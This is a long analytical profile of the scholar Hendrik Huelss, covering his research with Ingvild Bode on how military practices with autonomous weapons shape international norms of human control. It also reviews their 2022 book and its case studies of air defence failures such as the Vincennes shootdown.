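# Hendrik Huelss: career and research on international norms and military AI

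## Training, posts and the collaboration with Ingvild Bode

Hendrik Huelss is an international relations scholar at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, in Odense. Huelss studies norms, the standards by which states and other actors judge what action is appropriate. Since the late 2010s, Huelss has mainly studied how weapons with autonomous or artificial intelligence (AI) functions change what states treat as acceptable force. Much of this research is with Ingvild Bode, who directs the centre. Bode and Huelss wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), and Bode has led all three funded military AI projects in which Huelss has taken part.

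Huelss studies how certain ways of using force come to seem normal, and how this affects the principles that governments profess in public. States rarely make a deliberate decision about how much a person must understand before a missile battery fires. Instead, a usual practice develops over some years as engineers design the system and armies write procedures and train crews.

### Norms, autonomous weapons and human control

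Constructivists in international relations hold that shared ideas shape what states want and do, alongside military power and economic interest. Norms are among the ideas they study most. Some norms are law, but many are unwritten, and calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Ruigrok (2026) quotes Bode's example of slavery, which once expressed an idea of appropriate behaviour, however abhorrent it looks now.

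Bode and Huelss study how norms emerge from practices, meaning patterned ways of doing things in a social setting, such as testing a weapon or training its crew. Researchers have mostly studied norms through public argument, in which a government or campaign group proposes a standard, diplomats debate it, and a treaty or declaration fixes the wording. Bode and Huelss think this approach starts too late. As Bode pointed out to Ruigrok, armies used landmines for decades before any convention dealt with them, and a sense of what was normal could form during that time.

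An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does this using its own sensors and software, whereas a remote-controlled drone relies on a distant crew to make those choices. Weapons with some of these functions have long been in service, including air defence systems, active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. According to *The role of AI in warfare*, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, states use more than 130 systems that can track targets autonomously. This figure is not a count of AWS in the strict sense, because a system can track targets without being able to select and attack them.

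People usually supervise these systems, but what that supervision amounts to is disputed. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the missing standard of how much people must understand and decide when a weapon applies force. In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, an outline from July 2020, Bode wrote that most states reject force without any human control but do not agree on when control stops being meaningful. For example, an air defence operator whose screen marks an object as a target must approve or refuse, sometimes within ten seconds, which Bode considers hardly enough time to verify the target independently. The operator has formally made the decision, but Bode and Huelss return repeatedly to the harder question of whether the operator exercised control or rubber-stamped the machine's output.

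Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have argued over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Bode (2019) showed in *Norm-making and the Global South* that a growing number of states from the Global South supported a preventive ban on fully autonomous systems. States that were developing such weapons resisted a new regulatory framework, and by early 2025 governments had still not agreed on whether these weapons required new law. The delay matters to the argument about practices because armies kept designing and using the weapons in the meantime.

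### From the European Union to weapons

Huelss came to this subject from research on the foreign policy of the European Union. On the staff profile of the University of Southern Denmark, Huelss lists a Diplom in political science from Potsdam (the older German degree, at master's level), an MSc in European politics and governance from the London School of Economics, a PhD in political science from Copenhagen and an MBA in sustainability management from Leuphana University of Lüneburg. The doctorate dates from April 2011, according to the author's note that accompanies an early article by Huelss, *A Force for Good Governance?*

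That article starts from "normative power Europe", the political scientist Ian Manners's idea that the EU is powerful because it can shape what other states regard as normal. Manners had in mind principles such as liberty, democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Huelss asked what happens to these principles when officials apply them to a foreign government, and later studied the same problem in relation to weapons. In the article, Huelss compared the EU's understanding of "good governance" with that of other international bodies. The International Monetary Fund, for example, confined itself to economic matters, such as an efficient public sector or corruption on a scale that could affect the whole economy. Huelss concluded that the EU promoted its own mixture of political and economic elements.

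But the EU concentrated on technical and administrative reform. Officials turn a principle into a standard and the standard into benchmarks, and then measure countries against them. Huelss saw a danger that people could come to mistake this technical procedure for the political programme. Huelss used the word "operationalization" for turning an abstract norm into something that people can measure or carry out, and the term became central to the later work.

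Huelss spent almost two years in Japan between 2013 and 2015, partly as a visiting fellow at the EU Studies Institute in Tokyo, at Keio University, according to the University of Kent's *Research Fellows* (2016). This project page dates from the start of Huelss's time in England, when Huelss was a postdoctoral researcher at Kent's School of Politics and International Relations and its Global Europe Centre, and an associated researcher at the Centre for Advanced Security Theory in Copenhagen. Huelss was still working on European topics, namely gender policy towards the EU's neighbours after the Arab Spring and the norms behind the sanctions on Russia. The approach drew on governmentality, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for governing through techniques, knowledge and measurement as well as through law. But Huelss was also developing a project on "the agency of security technologies",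 meaning what technologies themselves contribute to decisions about security.

Huelss soon turned to weapons. A 2017 article dealt with the operationalization of norms in general. In 2018 Bode and Huelss published *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, and Huelss, still at Kent, took up the same theme alone in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*. The new subject was closely related to the old one, because a benchmark for good governance and a procedure for approving targets both turn a broad principle into steps that someone can carry out, and doing so may alter the principle.

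Huelss moved from Kent to the University of Southern Denmark in Odense in 2020, starting as an assistant professor. The manuscript of Bode and Huelss's 2022 book and the university staff page *Hendrik Huelss*, from 2023 or later, both list that title. By the spring of 2026 Huelss was an associate professor. Huelss is also an associate editor of *Global Society*, an interdisciplinary journal of international studies.

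### Who led what

According to The Conversation, Bode completed a doctorate at Tübingen in 2013, held a postdoctoral fellowship in Tokyo until 2015, and then joined Kent as a lecturer, becoming a senior lecturer in 2018. Huelss was in Japan during the same years as Bode, but their joint work on weapons developed at Kent. The 2018 article lists Bode as a lecturer there and Huelss as a postdoctoral researcher. Bode also received a grant that year for research on lethal autonomous weapons and changing norms.

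The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, then gave Bode a much larger grant, a Starting Grant for early-career researchers. According to the University of Southern Denmark's announcement, *European grant for political scientist*, Bode was still employed at Kent but had applied together with the Danish university. Bode moved to Odense with the project. The ERC lists the grant as €1,499,759, or about 11 million Danish kroner. The university's figure of 1.1 million kroner must be wrong, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

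The AutoNorms project, in full "Transforming Norms Research through Practices: Weaponised Artificial Intelligence, Norms, and Order", began in August 2020. As principal investigator, Bode designed the project and answered for it to the funder. Huelss was a senior researcher in a team of six. Huelss and Bode share credit equally for their joint book and articles, while the project's official reports describe the work of the whole team.

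### How AutoNorms worked

Bode's plan was to follow norms through four settings, on the assumption that no single one would show how ideas about AWS take hold.

In the military setting, Bode expected two attitudes to conflict. Autonomous weapons react faster than people, which appeals to those who see war as a means to an end, but they fit poorly with ideas of courage and honour. The United States showed both attitudes. Its military doctrine called for more investment in autonomy, yet it had cancelled several programmes because it was reluctant to leave decisions to kill to machines. The transnational political setting included the CCW talks, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee and activists such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

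"Dual-use" refers to technology with both civilian and military applications. Here the project looked at whether progress on technology such as self-driving cars would carry over to weapons. Bode had doubts, because a battlefield in a city is far less orderly than a motorway, and even a change in the weather can make an autonomous car hard to predict. This setting also covered resistance from inside the industry, such as Google employees' protest against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. The last setting, popular imagination, covered fiction, film and media images. In Western stories, robots often turn on their owners, whereas Japanese society has a reputation for a more complicated affinity with them. Bode left open whether such attitudes influence what people think of armed robots.

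The team compared these settings in China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Bode chose these four because they had invested most in military AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries, and therefore seemed most likely to influence norms. Their positions differed considerably. Russian diplomats questioned whether AWS existed while Russian manufacturers were reportedly developing weapons with autonomous targeting. China appeared open to a legal ban but defined the banned systems in an unusual way. The team later added France and India, according to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's report for August 2023 to January 2025. Studying probable leaders is a good way to find out where a norm begins, but it is less informative about whether the many states that only buy such weapons later accept the norm.

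If norms form in testing grounds and control rooms, researchers need to know what happens there, but most of it is secret. The 2020 plan named five methods: a database of weapons systems, interviews, participant observation, image analysis and surveys of public attitudes. According to Ruigrok's 2026 account, the team attended UN meetings, talked to diplomats and officials in confidence, read manufacturers' brochures and press releases, and compared weapons with civilian products that use similar technology. Nobody could watch Russian or Chinese exercises. Cases in which air defences shot down friendly aircraft were useful because they led more people to talk about how the systems operated. The team's reconstruction is careful but relies mostly on indirect evidence, such as manufacturers' brochures, which are better evidence of what a weapon is supposed to do than of how its crew uses it.

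The team's main conclusion from this material, as described in the report on CORDIS, is that a norm of human control with only a "minimum quality" is emerging. Under this norm, people keep a reduced role in particular decisions to use force, and those involved regard that role as normal and appropriate.

The university gives two end dates for AutoNorms. The text of Huelss's profile gives 2020 to 2025, the period Bode first announced, but the profile's list of projects gives 31 July 2026. The EU record confirms the start in August 2020. It includes a report from the team that covers work up to January 2025 and says that further analysis is planned, which fits either end date. The later date is more exact and probably reflects an extension. The length of Huelss's own post is also unclear. The older staff page lists Huelss as a senior researcher from August 2020 to July 2023, while the current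 profile lists Huelss as an "affiliated" senior researcher. Most likely, Huelss was on the project's payroll for three years and had a looser tie to it afterwards.

### AutoPractices and HuMach

Bode built a second project, AutoPractices, on the idea that if practices make norms, people can change a norm by changing their practices. It ran from 1 June 2024 to 31 December 2025 on an ERC Proof of Concept grant, which helps researchers put earlier results to use. Bode led the project and Huelss took part. According to CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies*, the plan was to show the people who design and use AI-integrated weapons how their habits affect human control, work out better practices with them at three workshops, and circulate the result as a toolkit. The collaborators included Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research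 Institute and Shimona Mohan of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who took part in a personal capacity. At a UN meeting in June 2026, Bode (2026) drew on the project to argue that a person's presence alone does not guarantee judgement or control.

The HuMach project, short for "Human-Machine Interaction", examines the theory behind that claim. It studies "distributed agency", the idea that when operators and AI systems work together, neither acts or decides entirely on its own. Bode is again the leader and Huelss a participant. The project runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028. The Independent Research Fund Denmark is supporting it with 5.8 million kroner through a Sapere Aude starting grant to Bode, according to the University of Southern Denmark.

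In a 2025 submission to the UN, Huelss and four colleagues set out the AutoNorms team's definition of human agency, which is the capacity to understand what a system does and what effects it will have in a given context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act so that someone remains responsible. An operator with ten seconds to approve a target might be formally responsible but unable to understand the system's effects or deliberate properly.

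## How practice can make norms: the articles of 2017 to 2020

The theory behind the weapons research comes from an article on human rights policy. In *After decision-making*, Huelss (2017) asked what happens to a norm after governments have agreed on it. Most researchers had studied the agreement and whether governments kept to it. Followers of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had looked more closely at action, but focused on people who act on practical know-how without stopping to think. Officials who run a programme for years, by contrast, have to choose forms, statistics and evaluation criteria, and Huelss argued that these choices help determine what the norm means.

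### Measuring human rights

In one of Huelss's examples, an agency can pursue gender equality by counting the girls enrolled in school or by building a school for girls in a rural district. An agency that counts enrolments will see a problem where enrolment is low and a success where it rises, regardless of what the girls learn. The agency then reports its figures to policymakers, who plan the next programme around them, in what Huelss calls a feedback loop.

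Huelss used Michel Foucault's lectures on governmentality from the late 1970s to explain how a measurement can become a standard. Foucault distinguished two ways of governing, which he called discipline and security. Under discipline, an authority starts with a model of correct behaviour and trains people to fit it, a process Foucault called "normation". Under security, the authority starts by measuring how a population actually behaves, plots the distribution and takes the normal range as its standard. Foucault called this "normalization" in the strict sense and traced it to the statistical methods of the eighteenth century.

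The PISA school tests show the difference. Every participating government agrees that good education matters. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the tests and scales the results to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A country that scores 450 is half a standard deviation below average, which gives its ministers a problem to solve, even though nobody first had to decide what children ought to know about the world. Huelss thought that most norms researchers considered only discipline, in which a fixed standard comes first and behaviour follows.

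Huelss's main case was the European Instrument for Democracy and Human Rights, an EU fund with €1.104 billion for 2007 to 2013 and €1.332 billion for 2014 to 2020. Officials needed figures to evaluate what the money achieved. The measures they proposed included the number of awareness-raising and training activities the fund supported, the average time taken to process a request for emergency support, and the number of individual "human rights defenders" under protection.

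If the last number rises, the EU may have reached more people in danger, which would be a success. Or more people may need protection because their government has become more repressive, and the EU's policy may be failing. Huelss also cited evidence that Western pressure and funding can provoke a backlash against local activists, in which case the EU could be protecting people from a danger it helped create. The count is the same in all these cases, and distinguishing them would require a detailed study of each country.

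Huelss acknowledged that the EU case does not fit either of Foucault's models well. Officials had no clear picture of an ideal human rights situation to judge countries against, and they did not systematically work out a normal range and push countries towards it. Huelss found the whole process "unsystematic and improvised", with indicators that seemed almost random.

This finding weakens the article's most ambitious claim, that abstract norms get their meaning only in technical procedures. If the indicators are nearly random, they can hardly have given human rights a definite new meaning. And Huelss can criticise the count of defenders only because people already have some idea of what it means to protect someone. A more modest claim is more plausible, that indicators determine what officials notice and pay for. An activist group that does not fit the assessment criteria gets neither money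 nor attention from the fund. Huelss worked from programme documents before the fund's mid-term review, so the article does not trace whether the counts changed any later decision. Huelss called for researchers to observe such institutions from the inside.

### From indicators to weapons

Bode had commented on drafts of that article, and the two soon applied its idea to weapons. In an October essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bode and Huelss (2017) urged readers to worry less about the killer robots of the future and more about "stupid" autonomous weapons. In basic robotics, an automated machine follows a fixed sequence of actions, whereas an autonomous one acts on what its sensors detect. A robotic vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, and so are some existing weapons.

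The British Ministry of Defence had just adopted a different definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent", which nobody had built. It classed as automated any system that responds to its sensors by following preset rules. Britain had also declared that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Bode and Huelss pointed out that this declaration ruled out very little under the new definitions. As with the EU fund, a technical document determined how much a public commitment would mean in practice.

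Bode and Huelss made the full argument in their 2018 article, which criticised constructivism on two points. First, they argued that constructivists start too late, with public deliberation, even though armies had used landmines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons before states negotiated comprehensive rules on them. Second, they argued that constructivists concentrate on fundamental norms, such as human rights or non-proliferation, and neglect the procedural norms of organisations.

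A fundamental norm concerns what is morally right, and governments have to defend it in public. A procedural norm concerns what works in a particular organisation, which in an army includes efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. A soldier can meet all these procedural standards and still do something the public would find unacceptable.

The political scientist Antje Wiener had already ranked fundamental norms above "organizing principles", and those above "standardized procedures", with less moral dispute at each step down. Bode and Huelss borrowed this scheme but argued that procedures have moral content of their own, rather than merely carrying out the principles above them. They suggested that procedures may even be more powerful because so few people argue about them.

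### How efficiency could become acceptability

Bode and Huelss gave several reasons why a military preference for autonomy might spread to the public, beginning with speed. The crew of a remote-controlled aircraft receives data over a communication link, decides what to do and sends a command back. This takes time, and an enemy can interfere with the link. A weapon that selects its own targets avoids both problems and can process more data than a person can. Commanders therefore have a practical reason to move human decisions to an earlier stage, such as programming. Once one military has done this, its rivals fear falling behind.

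At this point the practice is appropriate only by military standards. But some of its advantages also appeal to voters. Autonomous weapons keep a country's own soldiers out of danger, and their supporters argue that they could reduce civilian deaths and cost less than soldiers in the long run. Bode and Huelss cited an estimate that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had spent $213 billion on medical and disability payments during the "War on Terror" between 2001 and 2016. Because protecting troops is both efficient for the army and right in the eyes of the public, voters may come to accept the weapons without ever having discussed whether a machine should decide to kill.

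American drone strikes were their main example. Supporters defended the strikes as "surgical" and safe for US troops, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". Bode and Huelss accepted that the strikes had not created customary international law, which requires both a dense and consistent practice among states and a belief that the law requires or permits it. Neither condition was met. But they argued that the strikes set a precedent that other states could exploit and that made further use of drones harder to challenge.

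The poll is weak evidence for this. A single survey cannot show that opinion changed, let alone that drones changed it, and people who feared terrorism might have approved of any strike on a supposed threat. Fairleigh Dickinson University published the poll under a title that began "Public Says It's Illegal to Target Americans Abroad", so respondents had evidently not given up on legal limits. The use of drones can show how a new weapon becomes politically normal, but because human crews decide when drones fire, it provides little evidence of whether the public would accept a weapon that chooses its own targets.

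Bode and Huelss conceded that some military norms work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, as the cancelled American programmes showed. Software was poor at reading faces and body language, and developers tested it in simplified scenarios without civilians. They also cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it to superiors who might have retaliated. They argued that a system confined to preset parameters could not have sensed that something was wrong with the data.

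Even so, they concluded that current trends pointed towards AWS, "with disastrous consequences for use of force thresholds". This is a forecast, and the article offers no way to weigh the two procedural norms involved, the pressure for speed and the attachment to control, against each other. Which one prevails probably varies between armed forces and tasks. A navy may let a machine intercept missiles but refuse to let it choose human targets.

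### What the machine shows the operator

In the two solo articles, Huelss pays closer attention to the people who operate the weapons. *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (*Global Policy*, 2019) argues that the diplomats in Geneva were too preoccupied with autonomy. Pilots and operators of drones or cruise missiles already depend on what their systems show them, and they often have no independent grounds for doubting it. Huelss therefore considers the degree of autonomy less important than how people and machines work together.

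Huelss suggested that armed forces might settle what meaningful human control means before diplomats do, because each system in service already reflects some idea of how much control is enough. His example was an American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The crew were cleared because they had followed procedures.

Huelss also revised the earlier scheme by dividing fundamental norms into legal norms, which prohibit, and ethical norms, which prescribe. Both are supposed to shape what people normally do, whereas procedural norms grow out of it. Huelss defined normal action as statistically average behaviour, returning to Foucault's contrast from the 2017 article.

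That contrast is central to Huelss's *Norms are what machines make of them*, published in *International Political Sociology* (online 2019, print 2020). An ideal remote-controlled weapon would be a case of discipline, because people set the rules and the weapon carries out the operator's intention. Weapons with more autonomy come closer to Foucault's idea of security, because software assesses what is normal in a situation and people or machines act on the assessment.

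Machine learning makes this analogy literal. In supervised learning, engineers train a program on examples for which they already know the correct answer. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in the data without being given correct answers. If it treats the most common pattern of movement in an area as normal, anyone who moves differently stands out, even though no parliament or commander has decided that this behaviour is suspicious. Even the engineers may not be able to reconstruct how the program arrived at its result.

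Here Huelss disagreed with Aradau and Blanke, who argued in *Governing others* (2018) that detecting anomalies is a new logic of security that no longer fits the old opposition between normal and abnormal. Huelss replied that detection is only the first step. Someone still has to act on an anomaly, and the old opposition then returns, because the unusual person becomes a person to be dealt with. The statistical result then guides both how that person's behaviour is judged and the response to it.

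Huelss's reply is convincing about what can happen after detection, but the claim that any deviation from the average "will be counteracted" goes too far. Analysts can ignore alerts, and they must ignore most of them if a program produces thousands. People also choose the data, the threshold for an alert and the response to it. The article's title overstates the role of machines, but its theory is more careful and treats agency as shared between people and machines. Huelss also acknowledged that armed forces might limit their use of machine learning because they want systems whose decisions they can explain.

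### Norm, habit or breach

None of these articles measures a change in norms. The 2018 article sets out a research programme, and Huelss presented the 2019 article on machines as a theoretical contribution that should lead to empirical studies. A more basic difficulty is recognising a new norm. Bode and Huelss assumed that new standards become procedural norms once the practices behind them are widespread, although plenty of widespread behaviour is only habit.

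Philosophers and social scientists usually require more than regular behaviour before they call something a norm. In *Norms-like Patterns*, Butterfill quotes a definition by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, for whom a norm requires that a group generally accept certain principles. Cristina Bicchieri, whom Butterfill also discusses, accepts that habits can guide people in a normative way, but only if the habits work much as attitudes would. If most crews approve a recommended target within a few seconds, this may be only a habit. It looks like a norm if a slower crew has to explain itself, or if a fast crew can defend a mistake by saying that this is how the job is done. The clearing of the Patriot crew is evidence of a norm because investigators used the procedure as a standard for assigning blame.

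International lawyers face the same problem, which is why they look for a belief about the law as well as a practice. Bode and Huelss had good reason to set this test aside, since they were not trying to show that the law had changed, but they did not replace it with another.

They could reasonably answer that a demand for openly stated principles would reintroduce public deliberation and miss the standards that people follow without discussing them. Studying military training could avoid this problem, because what instructors correct and what they let pass shows which standards an army enforces, even if nobody has written them down. Military secrecy would be an obstacle, as it was for AutoNorms.

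In the *Bulletin*, Bode and Huelss mentioned the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War as a practice that undermined agreed norms. But a rule can lose its force without a new standard replacing it. What the rule-breakers say is often the best clue to whether a new standard is emerging. Those who deny or excuse what they did still recognise the old rule, while those who defend it as proper conduct may be proposing a new one. The United States defended its drone strikes in this way, arguing that the states where it carried them out were "unwilling or unable" to act against terrorists. This formula is better evidence of a changing norm than the number of strikes, but it is also a public legal argument, so it fits the older account of how norms emerge at least as well as the new one.

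The distinction between the two kinds of norm may not be neutral. In a review of the 2022 book, Air University Press objected that Bode and Huelss "imply that procedural norms are somehow less legitimate than deliberative ones". The objection applies to their earlier work too. In the *Bulletin* essay, they called it unfortunate that legal and ethical norms tend to give way when procedural norms prevail. But a norm is not bad just because it grew out of military practice. A procedure may protect civilians better than a vague principle does, and a parliament can deliberate at length and still approve something cruel.

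Public texts are also still useful evidence. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examined human control as an emerging norm partly through documents that governments had agreed on, including the principles adopted by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. These documents show what governments say they consider appropriate, which a count of weapons or strikes does not, but they don't show how much control an operator has once a weapon is in use.

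## The 2022 book and its evidence from air defence systems

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss apply the theory from their articles to weapons that armed forces have operated for decades. They argue that states are setting a standard for human control by developing, testing and using these weapons, while diplomats in Geneva still disagree about definitions. They call this "silent norm-making", since no government proposes the standard and no conference adopts it.

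Chapter 1 explains the technology, follows the Geneva talks up to January 2021 and surveys what lawyers and ethicists have written about AWS. Bode and Huelss object that both groups begin with a fixed idea of what is right and ask whether a weapon satisfies it, and so overlook the possibility that the weapon changes the idea. Chapter 2 is a history of earlier weapons, and chapter 3 deals with armed drones. States that used drones stretched the legal tests for self-defence, such as how imminent a threat must be, and Bode and Huelss think governments agree less about these tests than they did ten years earlier.

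Chapter 4 develops the idea of procedural norms, the organisational standards described in the 2018 article. In chapter 5, Bode and Huelss look for these norms in how crews operate air defence systems.

### Four earlier weapons

Chapter 2 compares the histories of submarines, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. States regulated the first three only after using them in war. They banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational, through a protocol to the CCW that took effect in 1998.

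The comparison supports their earlier point that law tends to arrive late. It gives less support to their claim that early use shapes the later standard. Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the norm that followed was against its use. If air defence followed the same pattern, a series of disasters might lead to stricter rules rather than looser ones.

Bode and Huelss have grounds for expecting a different outcome. Gas was a distinct weapon with visible victims, while autonomy enters many kinds of weapon through small technical changes that attract little political attention. This may also make the ban on blinding lasers hard to repeat, since a treaty can name a single-purpose device more easily than a function that engineers add to existing equipment. Bode and Huelss use the laser ban more narrowly, to answer some governments' objection that regulating AWS would hold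 back useful civilian technology. Chemicals and lasers also had civilian uses, and states still banned the weapons.

### What the machine leaves to the operator

An air defence system detects and tracks aircraft or missiles and can shoot them down. At least 89 armed forces have one. Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 of these systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and described in detail how they have failed. Tom Watts was then a lecturer at Hertfordshire University. Huelss commented on a draft of the study.

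In manual mode, the radar and software show the operators information about an approaching object, and the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, which the operators have to switch on, the software selects and engages targets within limits people have set beforehand, while the operators watch and can intervene. In this mode, the Russian-made Tor-M1, for example, scans the sky and targets everything it does not recognise as friendly.

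Many systems also have settings in between. Aegis, which the US Navy uses on its warships, has four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, an operator controls any decision to use lethal force. The "casualty" mode lets the system fire in defence when the crew can no longer act. The American Patriot automates nearly everything except the final decision to launch.

In automatic mode, several short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. An operator who wants to stop an attack must notice a problem, understand it and act within that time. Navies wanted faster defences in the 1970s because anti-ship missiles that flew close to the water left crews too little time to react.

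Upgrades do not always reduce what the operator can do. The manufacturer of the Crotale system says that a new infrared camera lets operators see whether a mark on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Bode and Watts warn that their catalogue relies on public material, including advertising, and that armed forces rarely reveal the rules under which crews may fire. A navy may own a system with an automatic mode but hardly ever use that mode.

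### Five failures

Commander Jason Highley, a US Navy officer who reviewed the book for Air University Press, counts five failures in chapter 5. Bode and Watts also studied five, most likely the same ones. In three of them, crews shot down airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020. The other two were Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, one of which downed the British Tornado that Huelss had discussed in 2019.

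The Iran Air case is the clearest example of a crew and a machine failing together. In 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, American warships were protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. A year earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain had decided not to fire on it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then gave its commanders more freedom to use force.

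On 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter heading straight for them at about 450 knots. They reportedly sent warnings on military and civilian channels and treated the lack of an answer as a sign of hostile intent, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. At 10:51 the crew decided to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

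The ship's captain, Rogers, had heard from the control room that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but Aegis showed it climbing. Bode and Watts think the mistake probably came from how the system labelled aircraft. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, the number that another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it. Rogers did not know about the change. The number 4474 now belonged to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have found a descending plane. A senior air defence officer could have caught the error by checking the display, but did not.

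The Sides did not have Aegis, but it received the same radar data. Its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held fire. The ship's specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that the Vincennes launched its missiles. So a crew could judge the aircraft correctly in the time available. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of Aegis, because the crew of the Vincennes were also in a gunfight.

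The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to. Its long-range radar was supposed to give them more time to do this, but the ship was too close to the airport to benefit. The investigators thought that stress had probably contributed to the crew's mistakes. A seven-year research project followed, and the Navy redesigned the displays.

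The Tornado case supports the book's argument more directly. A Patriot battery misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radar missile. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, point out that the battery's crew were "in the loop" but lacked adequate information to challenge the system. They call human control "compromised" when a person makes the decision but has to rely on the machine to assess the situation. A Pentagon advisory panel also found that the Patriots in Iraq had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the attacks on friendly aircraft.

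The crew of a Tor-M1 in Tehran had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. They had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, and according to Iran, they tried to get permission to fire but could not reach their superiors. Still, the airliner's height, speed and route should have suggested a civilian flight.

The Malaysia Airlines case is weaker evidence because it shows little about the effects of automation. It does show the danger of using a launcher without its normal support. A Russian-made Buk launcher fired the missile, apparently without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it, so the crew may have known little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. Bode and Watts acknowledge that outsiders don't know how much control the crew had.

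### From accidents to a lower standard

To connect five accidents to a change in what armed forces accept, Bode and Huelss argue that engineers have transferred tasks to machines in small steps, and that operators who once controlled an engagement now mostly supervise it. Supervision is difficult because operators must recognise the rare case in which the machine or its data is wrong. Bode and Watts call such control "meaningless" in two senses. An operator has too little time and information to deliberate about a particular target, and the term "human control" has come to cover less and less over the years.

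When a system fails, officials tend to blame the crew and improve the training or the displays. Armed forces then keep adding automation, and more states buy the systems. Bode and Huelss infer that the operator's small role has become normal and acceptable.

The talks in Geneva give this inference some support. According to Bode and Huelss, some governments want to discuss only "fully autonomous" weapons and describe older systems as acceptable. Bode and Watts also cite a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots document for the view that two air defence systems, the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, do not threaten meaningful human control. If even campaigners for a ban accept these systems, the acceptance is probably widespread. These statements are better evidence of a norm than the accidents are, because they defend a practice as proper. This acceptance also explains why Bode and Huelss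 think a stricter standard would now be harder to negotiate, since it could call into question weapons that dozens of states rely on.

It is harder to show that the standard has fallen, because the five cases provide no baseline, such as what armed forces expected of operators before they introduced automatic modes. The Vincennes crew had about four minutes to decide in 1988 and the Tehran crew about ten seconds in 2020, but this difference is not evidence of a decline because the Tehran crew's Tor-M1 is a short-range system. The acceptance may also not extend beyond air defence to weapons that attack people.

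### Reviews and objections

Reviewers disagreed about how much the book proves. Arsenault (2022), reviewing it for *International Journal*, emphasised its account of the formal negotiations, in which some states deliberately promote vague rules. According to an extract from that journal on the publisher's page, the authors "demonstrate" that standards for AWS have already emerged. The page also quotes H-War, an online network of military historians, which called the book "pathbreaking", and the French journal *Politique étrangère*, which considered it highly relevant to understanding military AI. Publishers select praise, so readers can learn little about the book's weaknesses from these extracts.

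Highley thought the theory of procedural norms was new and useful but found several problems in the air defence chapter. One was that human failure was the root cause in all five cases, so they do little to show that autonomy is dangerous. Highley added that such failures may even support the argument that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people.

Bode and Huelss anticipate part of this objection in chapter 1. They use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. On this view, "human error" may accurately describe the last step in an accident but poorly explain the accident as a whole. The change of track number on the Vincennes and the panel's criticism of the Patriots are good examples. But this answer does not settle whether more automation would have saved lives.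 Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so letting it decide when to fire would not have solved the main problem in 1988. Better software might have, but five accidents are not enough to establish whether it would make fewer mistakes than crews do overall.

Highley also denied that modern air defences are truly autonomous. People design and program them, Aegis engages targets only as people prescribe, and a crew can leave automatic mode at any time. Aegis can also produce a clear explanation of its actions afterwards, unlike many machine-learning programs.

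The argument about design is too broad, because people design and program every machine. Bode and Huelss apply the word "autonomy" to what a system does after someone has activated it, and they place most current weapons between remote control and full autonomy. They say that existing systems could in principle attack without human intervention but do not currently do so. Highley's point about explanations is stronger. Aegis follows rules that engineers can inspect, so its failures cannot show what will happen when operators supervise machine-learning software that nobody can fully explain. But a clear record after the event does not help an operator who has only seconds to decide. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available before the launch, and the captain still received the wrong one.

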